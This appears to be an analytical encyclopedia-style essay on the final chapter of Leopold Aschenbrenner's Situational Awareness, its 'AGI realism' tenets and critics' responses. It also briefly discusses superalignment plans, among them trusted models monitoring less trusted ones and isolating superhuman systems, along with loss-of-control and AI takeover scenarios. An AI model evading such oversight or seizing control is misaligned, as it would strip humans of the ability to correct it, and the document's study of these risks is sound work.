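# "AGI Realism": The Closing Chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness

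## Aschenbrenner, his series and the dispute over AI risk before June 2024

AGI realism is a position on advanced artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, put forward in June 2024. It holds that AI far beyond human ability will be a matter of national security, and that the United States must build it first and must not mishandle it. Aschenbrenner presented it as an alternative to two camps that had been arguing over AI since about 2022. He used the name "doomers" for people who think advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, many of whom want a pause in its development. The other camp called itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

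The name "AGI realism" comes from the last chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the coming decade of AI that he released on June 4. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), counted 165 pages and 50,000 words. The last chapter is short and assumes the conclusions of the earlier ones, so a reader needs to know those first.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Aschenbrenner uses the term for a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a lower bar than doing every human job because it leaves out robotics. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Aschenbrenner separates this from the question of which aims are good.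 His concern is whether anyone can make a very capable system obey even simple limits, such as not lying and not breaking the law.

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he worked on the Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI smarter than its makers. No such AI existed to test, so he and his colleagues instead studied what happened when a small, weak model supervised a large, strong one, such as GPT-2 supervising GPT-4. The strong model performed better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

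OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety research document; The New Atlantis reports that OpenAI saw this as leaking sensitive information. Aschenbrenner also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had earlier warned the board about weak security in a memo, and that the company cited the warning when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. A course guide from Aalborg University says he was fired "after raising security concerns", which is correct about the order of events but doesn't say whether the concerns were the cause. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the series, and critics soon held that against him.

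### Pause or accelerate

The dispute reached the general public in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. They held different views of the danger, and many were not doomers in any strict sense. The letter listed propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation.

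Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for some two decades. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he described as a "poorly organized list of individual rants", he explained why he expected AGI to kill everyone. One of his main reasons was that alignment has to work the first time it is tried on a system capable of killing us. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. He refused to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *Time* on March 29, 2023, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted a worldwide and indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he wanted states to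 be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

Others who worried about AI risk wrote more about competition than about the technical problem. *AGI in sight*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT appeared, describes the race between developers as the "worst game of chicken ever" and points out that nobody had predicted GPT-3's abilities. Aschenbrenner adopted this picture of a dangerous race but drew a different conclusion from it.

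Effective accelerationism started in 2022 as an online subculture. That July two of its founders, under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published a set of principles that drew heavily on thermodynamics. They argued that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, that civilisation should go along with this, and that intelligence need not remain biological. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a less abstract version to a much larger audience. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", arguing that people would die whom AI could have saved if it had developed faster.

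The camps disagreed as sharply about the state's role as they did about risk and speed. Yudkowsky wanted states to cooperate in enforcing a ban, by force if necessary. Accelerationists distrusted regulation, and Andreessen particularly feared that the large AI companies would help write rules that shut out start-ups and open-source developers. But he wanted government and industry to work together against China so that American AI would dominate. Neither camp was asking Washington to build superintelligence itself.

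### The 2023 essay

On the day *Time* published Yudkowsky's article, Aschenbrenner posted *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) on his blog, For Our Posterity. Unlike Yudkowsky, he criticized complacency about how many people were working on the problem. He wrote that AI safety looked from a distance like a crowded and well-funded field, but he counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. OpenAI had about seven people out of a staff of about 400 working on "scalable alignment", the alignment of systems too capable for humans to supervise.

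The quality of the work worried him more than the headcount. The standard technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. It worked well on the chatbots of 2023. But it needs raters who can tell good behaviour from bad, and a superhuman system's plans might run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no human can judge. He thought most of the alternatives were either theory too remote from real models or attempts to understand a network's internals that would take too long. The laboratories planned to stretch RLHF as far as it would go and then get AI to help. He considered this the closest thing to a workable plan, but still far too improvised to be the main plan.

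Even so, Aschenbrenner said explicitly that he was not a doomer. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next 20 years at about 5 per cent, and he thought alignment was a solvable problem that hardly anyone had seriously tried to solve. He proposed a billion-dollar effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines.

In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner makes much the same complaint as in his 2023 essay. In 2023 he wrote that there was "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day" and that the number of "live players" was surprisingly small. In the chapter he writes that "there is no crack team coming to handle this" and uses the phrase "live players" again. The 2023 essay covers one research field, and its evidence is a headcount and a survey of research programmes that a reader could check.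 By 2024 he extends the complaint to scientists, military men and political leaders, and his evidence is mostly his own acquaintance with the people involved.

He had also changed his mind about when AGI would arrive. A note to the 2023 essay describes him as more uncertain about the timing than most people in his circle. He was inclined to expect AI to automate 90 per cent of research work, short of the 100 per cent he thought necessary to transform the world. Fourteen months later he told readers to expect AGI by 2027.

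### What the closing chapter takes for granted

The argument for that date is in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, and it is an extrapolation made in 2024 from trends up to that year. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, each of them a factor of ten. The computing power that developers used to train leading models had been growing by about 0.5 orders a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms had been worth about as much again, in the sense that each year developers could get the same performance from about a third of the computing power. Because the two gains multiply, their orders add:

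(0.5 + 0.5) orders a year × 4 years = 4 orders = 10,000-fold

The trends give four orders of magnitude of growth in "effective compute" over the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at about five orders, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six. He kept algorithms on trend, at two orders, so the extra order has to come from hardware, and he thought it plausible that someone would build a training cluster costing $100 billion or more by then. By his figures, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the step from a preschooler to a clever high-school pupil, took 4.5 to 6 orders, more than the trends give. His headline claim, another jump of the same size by 2027, therefore needs more than "straight lines on a graph", because spending on computing power would have to rise faster than its trend.

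He added to this the gains from what he called "unhobbling", which means unlocking abilities that a model already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. The evaluator METR had found that GPT-4's base model completed 5 per cent of a set of agent tasks, the version OpenAI released 20 per cent, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner thought the biggest remaining gain would come from giving models more time to think. In 2024 a model could make good use of a few hundred words of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human work. He saw no deep obstacle to millions of words, equivalent to months of work.

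Aschenbrenner argued that AGI, if it was within reach, would most likely arrive in the 2020s. Nobody knew how many orders of magnitude it would require, he reasoned, but the industry was on course to cover about ten of them that decade. Progress would then slow sharply, because spending could not keep multiplying once a single cluster cost a trillion dollars. He allowed that his estimate was very uncertain, and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training data and found no substitute. Most researchers expected a much longer wait. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted in August 2024 that the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers did not reach even odds of automating work such as AI research until 2060.

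In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the automated researchers work on AI itself. A leading laboratory had a few hundred human researchers in 2024, and Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million. He assumed that research would go ten times faster rather than a million times, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas and the new researchers would have no more of it than the old ones. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year. He expected a delay of a couple of years if the last tenth of a researcher's job proved hard to automate. The objection he found most compelling, from his friend James Bradbury, was that it isn't obvious that extra researchers speed things up, since tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and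 contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories.

A lead of this kind is worth little if a rival can copy it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes two things a spy could take: a finished model's weights, which are a large file of numbers, and the algorithmic secrets behind it, which he considers worth as much as ten to a hundred times more computing power. Google DeepMind, in his view probably the most secure of the laboratories, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where stopping North Korea required level 3. Even Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumed that China was already downloading everything. Aschenbrenner had a grievance against OpenAI over security, but he was not alone in his assessment. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that laboratory staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work.

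The chapter on alignment, *Superalignment*, describes the problem as Aschenbrenner had in 2023 but is more hopeful about solving it. He expected researchers to "muddle through" by aligning systems somewhat smarter than people with improved versions of existing methods, checking that those systems could be trusted, and then using millions of copies of them to work out how to align their successors. The pace frightened him because, with less than a year between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe. Even so, he ranked misalignment below other dangers, including new weapons of mass destruction and permanent dictatorships, and he mentioned having argued against a pause.

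*The Free World Must Prevail* discusses competition with other countries. Its main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological advantage lost 292 soldiers and killed tens of thousands. If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, perhaps even against an enemy with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country could stop for six months to check its systems if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He disagreed with people who wanted a pause because he thought a treaty would be too easy to break, since whoever broke it first might win everything. He relied instead on an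 American lead to provide time for caution.

The last step is *The Project*, a government-led AGI programme that Aschenbrenner expected to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He offered it mainly as a prediction. Washington had ignored covid until March 2020 and then spent trillions of dollars within weeks, and he expected it to turn to AI just as suddenly. He thought The Project could resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, perhaps as a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government, and would not have to mean nationalisation. But he also thought it the only sane option, because no start-up could keep out Chinese intelligence and no chief executive should command what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon. He was much less sure that the government would run it well, and complained that almost nobody had thought about the question.

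## What the closing chapter argues

*Parting Thoughts* is about five pages long and opens with a quotation from James Chadwick, the physicist who discovered the neutron. Aschenbrenner says Chadwick also wrote the 1941 British report that finally got the Manhattan Project going. Chadwick recalls realising in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. The ideas behind it could not stay "peculiar to us", and "some country would put them into action". He had nobody to talk to about it, began taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them 28 years later. The remark therefore dates from 1969 and probably comes from that April's *Oral history interview with James Chadwick*, in the American Institute of Physics catalogue.

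Aschenbrenner uses the analogy to assert that once scientists see that a weapon is possible, others elsewhere will too, and some state will build it. If superintelligence is like the bomb, a country that declines to build it only changes who builds it first. Chadwick does not say that his own side should hurry; Aschenbrenner leaves the reader to infer that.

The history supports the analogy only in part. The Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, but Germany, the rival the Allied scientists feared, never came close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, Chadwick's friend and colleague at Los Alamos, left the project in late 1944 when this became clear, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Aschenbrenner explains part of the German failure in the *Situational Awareness* chapter on security. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably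 serve in a reactor, and Leo Szilard talked him out of publishing. The German physicist Walther Bothe then mismeasured graphite and, with no published figure to check against, sent his country's programme towards heavy water. Aschenbrenner uses the story to argue for secrecy, but it also shows that "some country" can be years from the bomb while its rivals believe the race is close.

### The charges against doomers and e/accs

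After the quotation, Aschenbrenner flatly predicts that "we will have built superintelligence" before the decade is out. He briefly mentions the pundits who announce every year that deep learning has hit a wall, then turns to the people who do talk about AGI. He thinks their debate has split between "two fundamentally unserious rallying cries".

Aschenbrenner credits the doomers with foresight for worrying about AGI many years before it looked close. But he says their thinking has become "ossified" and lost touch with how deep learning behaves, their proposals are "naive and unworkable", and they don't engage with the threat from authoritarian states. His examples are "rabid claims of 99% odds of doom" and calls for an indefinite pause. He names nobody and doesn't argue for these criticisms here. He gives some support for the point about deep learning in the *Situational Awareness* chapter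 on alignment, where he notes that a model trained on human ratings of English answers also tends to behave well in French and Spanish. His criticism of calls for an indefinite pause applies to fewer people than it appears to, since Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite ban but the 2023 open letter asked for six months.

Aschenbrenner agrees with the e/accs on one point, that "AI progress must continue". Otherwise he calls them "a sham" and "dilettantes" who want to build "wrapper startups", companies that sell a thin product on top of someone else's model. He says they profess American freedom but take dictators' money. His most interesting charge is that they are "real stagnationists". He argues that an AI able to do everything they hope for could also do great harm, so anyone who denies the danger must be picturing only a better chatbot. This is a good argument against people who promise enormous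 power and no risk, but it doesn't fit the movement's founders, who were already writing in 2022 about intelligence that need not remain biological.

In arguing for AGI realism, Aschenbrenner agrees with the doomers that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and with the e/accs that a pause is wrong and America should build faster.

Aschenbrenner introduces the position as one on which "the smartest people in the space have converged", but he offers no names, survey or quotation as evidence. At the front of the series he thanks Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and others for discussions, which doesn't show that any of them hold the three tenets. In *The Project* he reports something close to the opposite of convergence. He had been raising the idea of a government programme with friends in San Francisco for a year, and he was most surprised that they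 had never considered it. He says most agreed once they had, but they did so after he raised the idea with them, and they agreed on only that one point.

### National security and American leadership

The first tenet is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* gives the reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks a country can make up for falling behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not for lacking superintelligence, because a rival's billions of automated scientists would improve every kind of weapon at once. He describes how the leader might disarm even a nuclear power by using better sensors to find its submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile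 launched.

This is conjecture, and Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there would be. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap of decades does to an army. The claim that a year or two of superintelligence would create such a gap rests entirely on his forecast of faster military research.

The tenet is worded as a description, and none of the three tenets mentions The Project. A reader could accept all three and still prefer private laboratories under strict regulation. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim about The Project "not normative, but descriptive", but he also argues that The Project is "the only way". He moves between forecast and advice throughout, so a "must" or a "will" can be either.

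"America must lead" is plainly advice, and Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for it. The political one is that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines a dictator with robot police who never disobey and lie detectors that find every dissenter. Such a dictator would be safe from the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. But he also admits there that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and that China might leave other countries alone. That chapter presents losing the race as a risk ("we risk it all"), whereas the closing chapter presents the end of liberty as certain.

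His other reason, given in brackets, is that American leadership is "the only path to safe AGI, too". This claim needs a longer discussion, which follows the description of the policies he attaches to the tenet.

He rules out a pause and asks for a rapid increase in American power production. The trillion-dollar training cluster in his forecasts would draw 100 gigawatts:

100 GW × 8,760 hours = 876 terawatt-hours a year

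The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, so one cluster would take a fifth of that. Aschenbrenner would use natural gas, exempt projects from federal environmental review, and let national security override climate commitments. He notes that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

He also wants America to control the core infrastructure, and particularly to keep it out of the Middle East. A host government could copy a model more easily with physical access to the machines, or it could seize the building. He is less worried about chip factories. He compares having them abroad to having uranium deposits there, and having data centres abroad to storing finished bombs there. In the earlier chapter he would accept clusters in close democratic allies, but he leaves this exception out of the tenet.

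The last two policies, tighter security and laboratories that "put the national interest first", are closely related. A security measure that slows a laboratory's research by 10 per cent puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors, so no laboratory wants to adopt it alone. The country would still be better off if the research were 10 per cent slower but secure than if it went at full speed and China stole it. Aschenbrenner eventually wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with researchers under constant monitoring. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal a model's weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought that only something like a government project would reduce the odds to single digits.

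### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner never sets out a formal argument for the bracketed claim about safety, but the parts of one are in *The Free World Must Prevail* and fit together as follows.

1. On the way to superintelligence, developers will sometimes need to slow down and check their systems.
2. They can afford this only if the nearest rival is further behind than the delay lasts.
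3. A treaty would not hold, so it cannot provide the time.
4. China cannot be trusted with the lead, so the United States must have a long one.

The second step is a subtraction. If the leader stops and the rival carries on, then

remaining lead = lead − delay

A country with a two-year lead could take six months to check its systems and still be 18 months ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same delay would put it four months behind a country that may not have checked anything. Aschenbrenner expects that nobody would stop in that position. Both countries would race through the most dangerous period, and he thinks the risk of self-destruction is greatest in this situation.

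I see no error in the subtraction, but it relies on three assumptions. The first is that the leader will know when to slow down. In the alignment chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that the science of measuring alignment is "still in its infancy", and he imagines the people in charge looking at acceptable test results that they don't really understand. The second is that the leader will choose to slow down, and Aschenbrenner says no laboratory had yet shown much willingness to make a major sacrifice for safety. The third is that nobody has stolen the leader's models.

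The argument also omits the difference between a country's lead and a laboratory's. If three American companies are level with one another and two years ahead of China, none of them can slow down without falling behind the other two. Aschenbrenner recognises this in *The Project*, where he says Western laboratories would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead". The argument therefore depends on a merger or an agreement among them, and the tenets include neither. A long lead may also provoke an attack. He expects a strong temptation to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy's lead becomes permanent. His remedy is to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits, once it is clear that America will win, in return for safety rules and a promise not to build rival systems.

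That deal would itself be a kind of treaty. Aschenbrenner objects to signing one before the race has a winner. Under the arms control of the 1980s, he argues, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained it little. If both had disarmed almost completely, a few hidden bombs would have been decisive. He thinks AI is like the second case. The argument is serious, but he concludes from it only that a good enough treaty is unlikely and that an American-led lead is "probably the safest path". In the closing chapter, he replaces "probably the safest" with "the only". Even if a lead is necessary, the argument doesn't show that it would be enough.

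### "We need to not screw it up"

The third tenet covers how a leader uses its lead. Aschenbrenner names two ways to fail. People might use the new weapons to destroy one another or lose control of the "alien species we're summoning". He calls these dangers "manageable" but says "improvising won't cut it".

This tenet is the least detailed of the three. The second tenet has five policies, while this one asks only for "good people" who bring more seriousness than anyone has so far. Aschenbrenner had better material in the alignment chapter, which proposes keeping the first superhuman systems on isolated machines, using trusted models to watch less trusted ones, removing biology and chemistry from training data, and giving a large share of computing power to alignment research if necessary. The tenet includes none of these proposals and no test for when to stop.

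Aschenbrenner's word "manageable" describes the technical problem better than it describes the people who have to solve it in time. He ends the alignment chapter by saying "we're counting way too much on luck". His plan in that chapter is to muddle through, which he calls in a footnote "in some sense a terrible plan" that might be all there is. It is hard to see how this differs from the improvising he rejects in the closing chapter.

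### "What if we're right?"

The second half of the chapter addresses readers who think Aschenbrenner "and all the other SF-folk are totally crazy". He replies that these people invented and built the technology, that they expect AGI this decade, and that many of them take his scenario very seriously. He argues that the consequences are enormous if they are right, so readers should take the possibility seriously without waiting to be sure.

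In the introduction to the series, Aschenbrenner gives a better reason to trust the people building AI, which is that they had followed the trend lines and correctly predicted the previous few years. That record is some evidence for their views on how capable AI will become. It is much weaker evidence for their views on Chinese strategy or the stability of treaties, where building neural networks confers no expertise. There is also a selection effect, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. And the appeal to stakes doesn't favour his tenets in particular, because a doomer can ask "what if we're right?" with just as much force and conclude that everyone should stop.

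He makes real concessions. He has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong, the error bars are very large, and what he has described is only "the single most likely scenario". A most likely scenario can still be unlikely. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

and will probably turn out wrong somewhere, even if no other story is likelier. (The numbers are only an illustration; he gives none.) These concessions sit oddly with the flat prediction at the top of the chapter and with tenets that contain no "if".

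Aschenbrenner then says that AGI has come to feel "extremely visceral". He says he can "basically tell you" which cluster will train it, roughly which algorithms it will use and which people will matter, though the chapter names none of them. This explains his conviction but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

### A few hundred people

The passage on who will handle all this is one of the best known in the series, and Axios made it the last of its ten takeaways. It contains three separate claims.

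The first is that few people have "situational awareness." Aschenbrenner estimates "perhaps a few hundred" in the world, and in the introduction he places most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He doesn't say how he counted or what someone has to believe to qualify. If the term means expecting roughly what he expects, it excludes informed people who disagree with him.

He next claims that for "the next few years of midgame", "the fate of the world rests on these ...". This doesn't follow from the first claim, because presidents, legislators, chip makers and the Chinese leadership can all change the outcome without understanding it. His evidence is that he knows, or is one introduction away from, "everyone who could plausibly run The Project". But he also expects Washington to take charge by 2027 or 2028 whatever anyone in San Francisco wants. The two views are compatible if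 the insiders influence how the government takes charge, though that is a smaller role than holding the fate of the world. *The Project* does leave open how early and how competently the government acts, and which allies join.

Aschenbrenner's last claim is that the insiders have a duty. He hopes they will take what is coming as "a solemn call to duty", and he now addresses them directly, saying that those holding things together "are you and your buddies and their buddies". A page earlier he was asking general readers to consider that the insiders might be right, but here he leaves those readers nothing to do except hope that the insiders behave well.

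Aschenbrenner ends by asking whether the free world will prevail and whether "we" will tame superintelligence or it will tame us. He then writes that "soon, the AIs will be running the world", which is why he calls the insiders' role a "final stewardship". He doesn't explain how AIs could run the world while America leads it, or whether they would still take orders from anyone.

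## The critics' case against AGI realism, June 2024 to early 2025

Most of the detailed replies to the series came from people who already took the dangers of AI seriously. Many thought Aschenbrenner's forecast at least plausible but objected to what he wanted America to do about it. Others disputed the forecast itself, as Kannegieter (2024) did in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

The accelerationists contributed much less. No e/acc writer seems to have answered the charge of being "real stagnationists" at any length, though much of the movement argues on social media, where a reply is easy to miss. The closest to a reply came from supporters of open development such as Ritwik Gupta, who praised the series but denied that innovation happens in secret. Open research may well move faster, but China can read it too, and Gupta's argument does not answer the charge about denying the risks.

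### Winning without alignment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published a long analysis in June 2024 after showing Aschenbrenner a draft and discussing it with him. He concluded that their views were closer than he had assumed. By his report, Aschenbrenner believes that a close race between countries or laboratories almost certainly ends badly, and that a government project is the only way to avoid one. He rejects the simple argument, which a reader could easily take from the series, that a race is inevitable and America might lose it, so America should do everything it can to win. He also agreed with Mowshowitz that everyone loses if developers push ahead without solving alignment, and that this will happen by default.

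So the plan depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and the two men disagreed about this. Mowshowitz gave only a 20 per cent chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, and a 5 per cent chance that limits people can understand would be enough to control a superintelligence. He put the chance of solving the problem at about 40 per cent given a lead of several years, large resources and the right attitude, and at perhaps 10 per cent given little time and no existing solution. A long lead would therefore quadruple the chance of success, which partly supports Aschenbrenner, but by the same estimates America would probably lose control of what it had built even if it won by years.

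Three more of Mowshowitz's estimates bear on the chapter's claim that American leadership is "the only path to safe AGI". He was 70 per cent confident that America would handle alignment more responsibly than China. He gave a "generous" 30 per cent chance that the difference would be large enough for America's conduct to count as responsible. He put the chance that no good deal with China exists at 60 per cent, or 80 per cent if he included the possibility that governments would fail to recognise or accept a good one.

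For American leadership to be the only path, it has to be a path, which requires something like the 30 per cent, and there has to be no other, which requires at least the 60. It is tempting to multiply them and get 18 per cent. But that assumes the two are independent, and a government careful enough to spend its lead on safety is probably also better at finding a deal. (The 70 per cent shouldn't enter at all, because the 30 already includes it.) Without knowing how the two are related, all that follows is

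0 ≤ P(responsible America and no good deal) ≤ 0.3

On these numbers, "the only path" is at most 30 per cent likely to be true. Mowshowitz treated the numbers as tentative. He warned readers that they would find inconsistencies, and said that learning more about China could quickly change his view of which country was more responsible.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied for the people the chapter calls doomers in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*. He agreed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and that the laboratories were "fundamentally unserious" about the risks and needed to secure their secrets. But he thought nobody was close to being able to control such a system, and that the normal result of continuing would be everyone's death. He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance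 to prohibit AI smarter than people. As a first step for governments not yet convinced, he proposed confining the most advanced development to a few monitored computing clusters, so that it would at least be possible to stop later. The same rules would apply to every signatory, with no exemption for governments.

The chapter calls such proposals "naive and unworkable", but Bensinger thought the phrase better described Aschenbrenner's own plan. He argued that the plan needs major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved slowly, and then a huge bureaucracy to apply them almost without error. He compared this to opening a lock with a thirty-digit combination. A ban needs governments to agree to prohibit something, which they do all the time. He also thought that China's leaders had shown little appetite for AGI so far, and that Aschenbrenner was "imagining a future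 problem into being".

Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this. In the series, he calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" and asks how climate treaties have gone, though he considers climate a much easier problem. A ban would also have to last, and it would become harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improved and a dangerous system needed a smaller cluster. One reader who replied to Bensinger made this point and added that "get everyone to agree with me" is the first step of many terrible plans. The same reader thought the choice came down to prior beliefs about doom. The ban looks like the bigger gamble at the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe that Aschenbrenner gave in 2023, but the race does at the 90 per cent that the reader attributed to Bensinger's institute. Another reader pointed out that a treaty would be far easier if Washington and Beijing both came to believe that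 nobody could control a superintelligence than if they came to believe only that it was powerful.

### Maps that pull the territory

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought many of Aschenbrenner's observations were correct but disliked the overall effect of Situational Awareness. "Maps pull the territory", he wrote, meaning that people act on a forecast and so change what happens. He thought this forecast pulled events towards catastrophe, even in the parts that offered solutions, and he didn't accept "this is just realism" as a defence. Another commenter gave the example of a map showing a town that doesn't exist. If enough buyers and sellers travel there expecting a market, a town grows up. Similarly, if officials in Washington and Beijing read that the other side is about to race, both have a reason to start.

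Relatedly, Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner reasoned by causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own act will cause. Mowshowitz prefers functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if everyone who reasons as it does reached the same conclusion. An American official using causal decision theory sees that China may race and decides that America must race too. An official using functional decision theory also notices that someone in Beijing can make the same argument, so the argument itself helps produce the race. Functional decision theory helps here only if the person in Beijing reasons the same way, which neither side can easily check.

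Securitisation theory offers a more developed version of the objection. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in a 1998 book, held that people make something a security matter partly by declaring it one. Someone with authority says a thing threatens the survival of a "referent object", usually the state. If the relevant audience agrees, measures that ordinary politics would forbid become acceptable. The danger may be real, but its size doesn't determine how people treat it. A country will not bomb a neighbour's power station because its pollution kills ten of the country's citizens a year, but it might well bomb the launch site if the neighbour fires a missile that kills five.

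Nathan Sears used the theory in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto to ask why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to the whole species. He studied ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each he found two competing framings, one that favours protecting humanity through restraint and cooperation and another that favours protecting the nation through strength. Where great powers preferred the national framing, they failed to contain the danger. After 1945, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals instead of adopting serious proposals for international control of atomic energy.

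In July 2024 a critic applied this history to Aschenbrenner. By the critic's count, the series uses "national security" 31 times, "humanity" six times and "existential" seven times. Three of the uses of "existential" are about the race with China, and only one is clearly about AI as a danger to humanity. Counting words is crude, but the first two tenets fit the national framing exactly.

Aschenbrenner wants America to treat AI as a matter of national survival, get well ahead, and then slow down. The critics' most damaging point is that the framing that creates the lead may also prevent the slowdown, because institutions that believe the nation's survival is at stake are bad at noticing that they are ahead. American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States had the advantage, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had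 failed.

The historical argument is weaker than this practical one. Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to reduce the danger, so the claim that failure is dangerous is true by definition. The critic presented it as a finding, but admitted that the wording was poor when a reader objected. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States may adopt a national framing because a weapon offers them a large military advantage, which a hole in the ozone layer does not, and that advantage would obstruct cooperation however the issue was framed.

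Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, show how a race can start even without rhetoric. Sears had argued that a threat to humanity is necessarily a threat to every state, so states that put survival first should remove it. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise but not the conclusion. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider as fatal as losing control themselves, whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because that is the smaller risk. The example partly supports Aschenbrenner, but the 20 per cent is a belief about China, and writing like his can raise it.

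Defenders of the series replied that Aschenbrenner's claims were about facts, that critics who thought them false should say why, and that there is nothing wrong with stating a true claim. This is right about much of the series. The laboratories' security, for example, was poor whether or not anyone wrote about it. The reply works less well for the prediction that two governments will race, whose truth depends partly on how many officials believe it. It doesn't cover "America must lead", which is advice that people can fairly judge by its consequences.

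The critics did not show that the series had the effect they feared. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, long before Aschenbrenner published anything about a race. The critics' own message could also be self-fulfilling. Saying that cooperation is possible may make it more likely, which is a good reason to say it but is not evidence that the claim is true.

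### Dominance and security

Conrad Kunadu, a student of international relations at Oxford, answered the tenets in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American commentators by releasing its R1 model. He disputed the first tenet, arguing that superior technology rarely decides wars because most wars are limited and neither side commits everything it has. The United States, whose economy is nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, spent $2.3 trillion on the war there, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Kunadu thought it dangerous to plan national security around a total war that is unlikely and would be catastrophic.

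Aschenbrenner could accept nearly all of this. He is worried about that unlikely war, or the threat of it, and a state that could disarm a nuclear rival would not need to occupy it to dictate terms. Kunadu concedes that technology would be critical in a total war. The Afghan example is better evidence against a different belief, that the strongest country can arrange the world as it likes. Kunadu also notes that the United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

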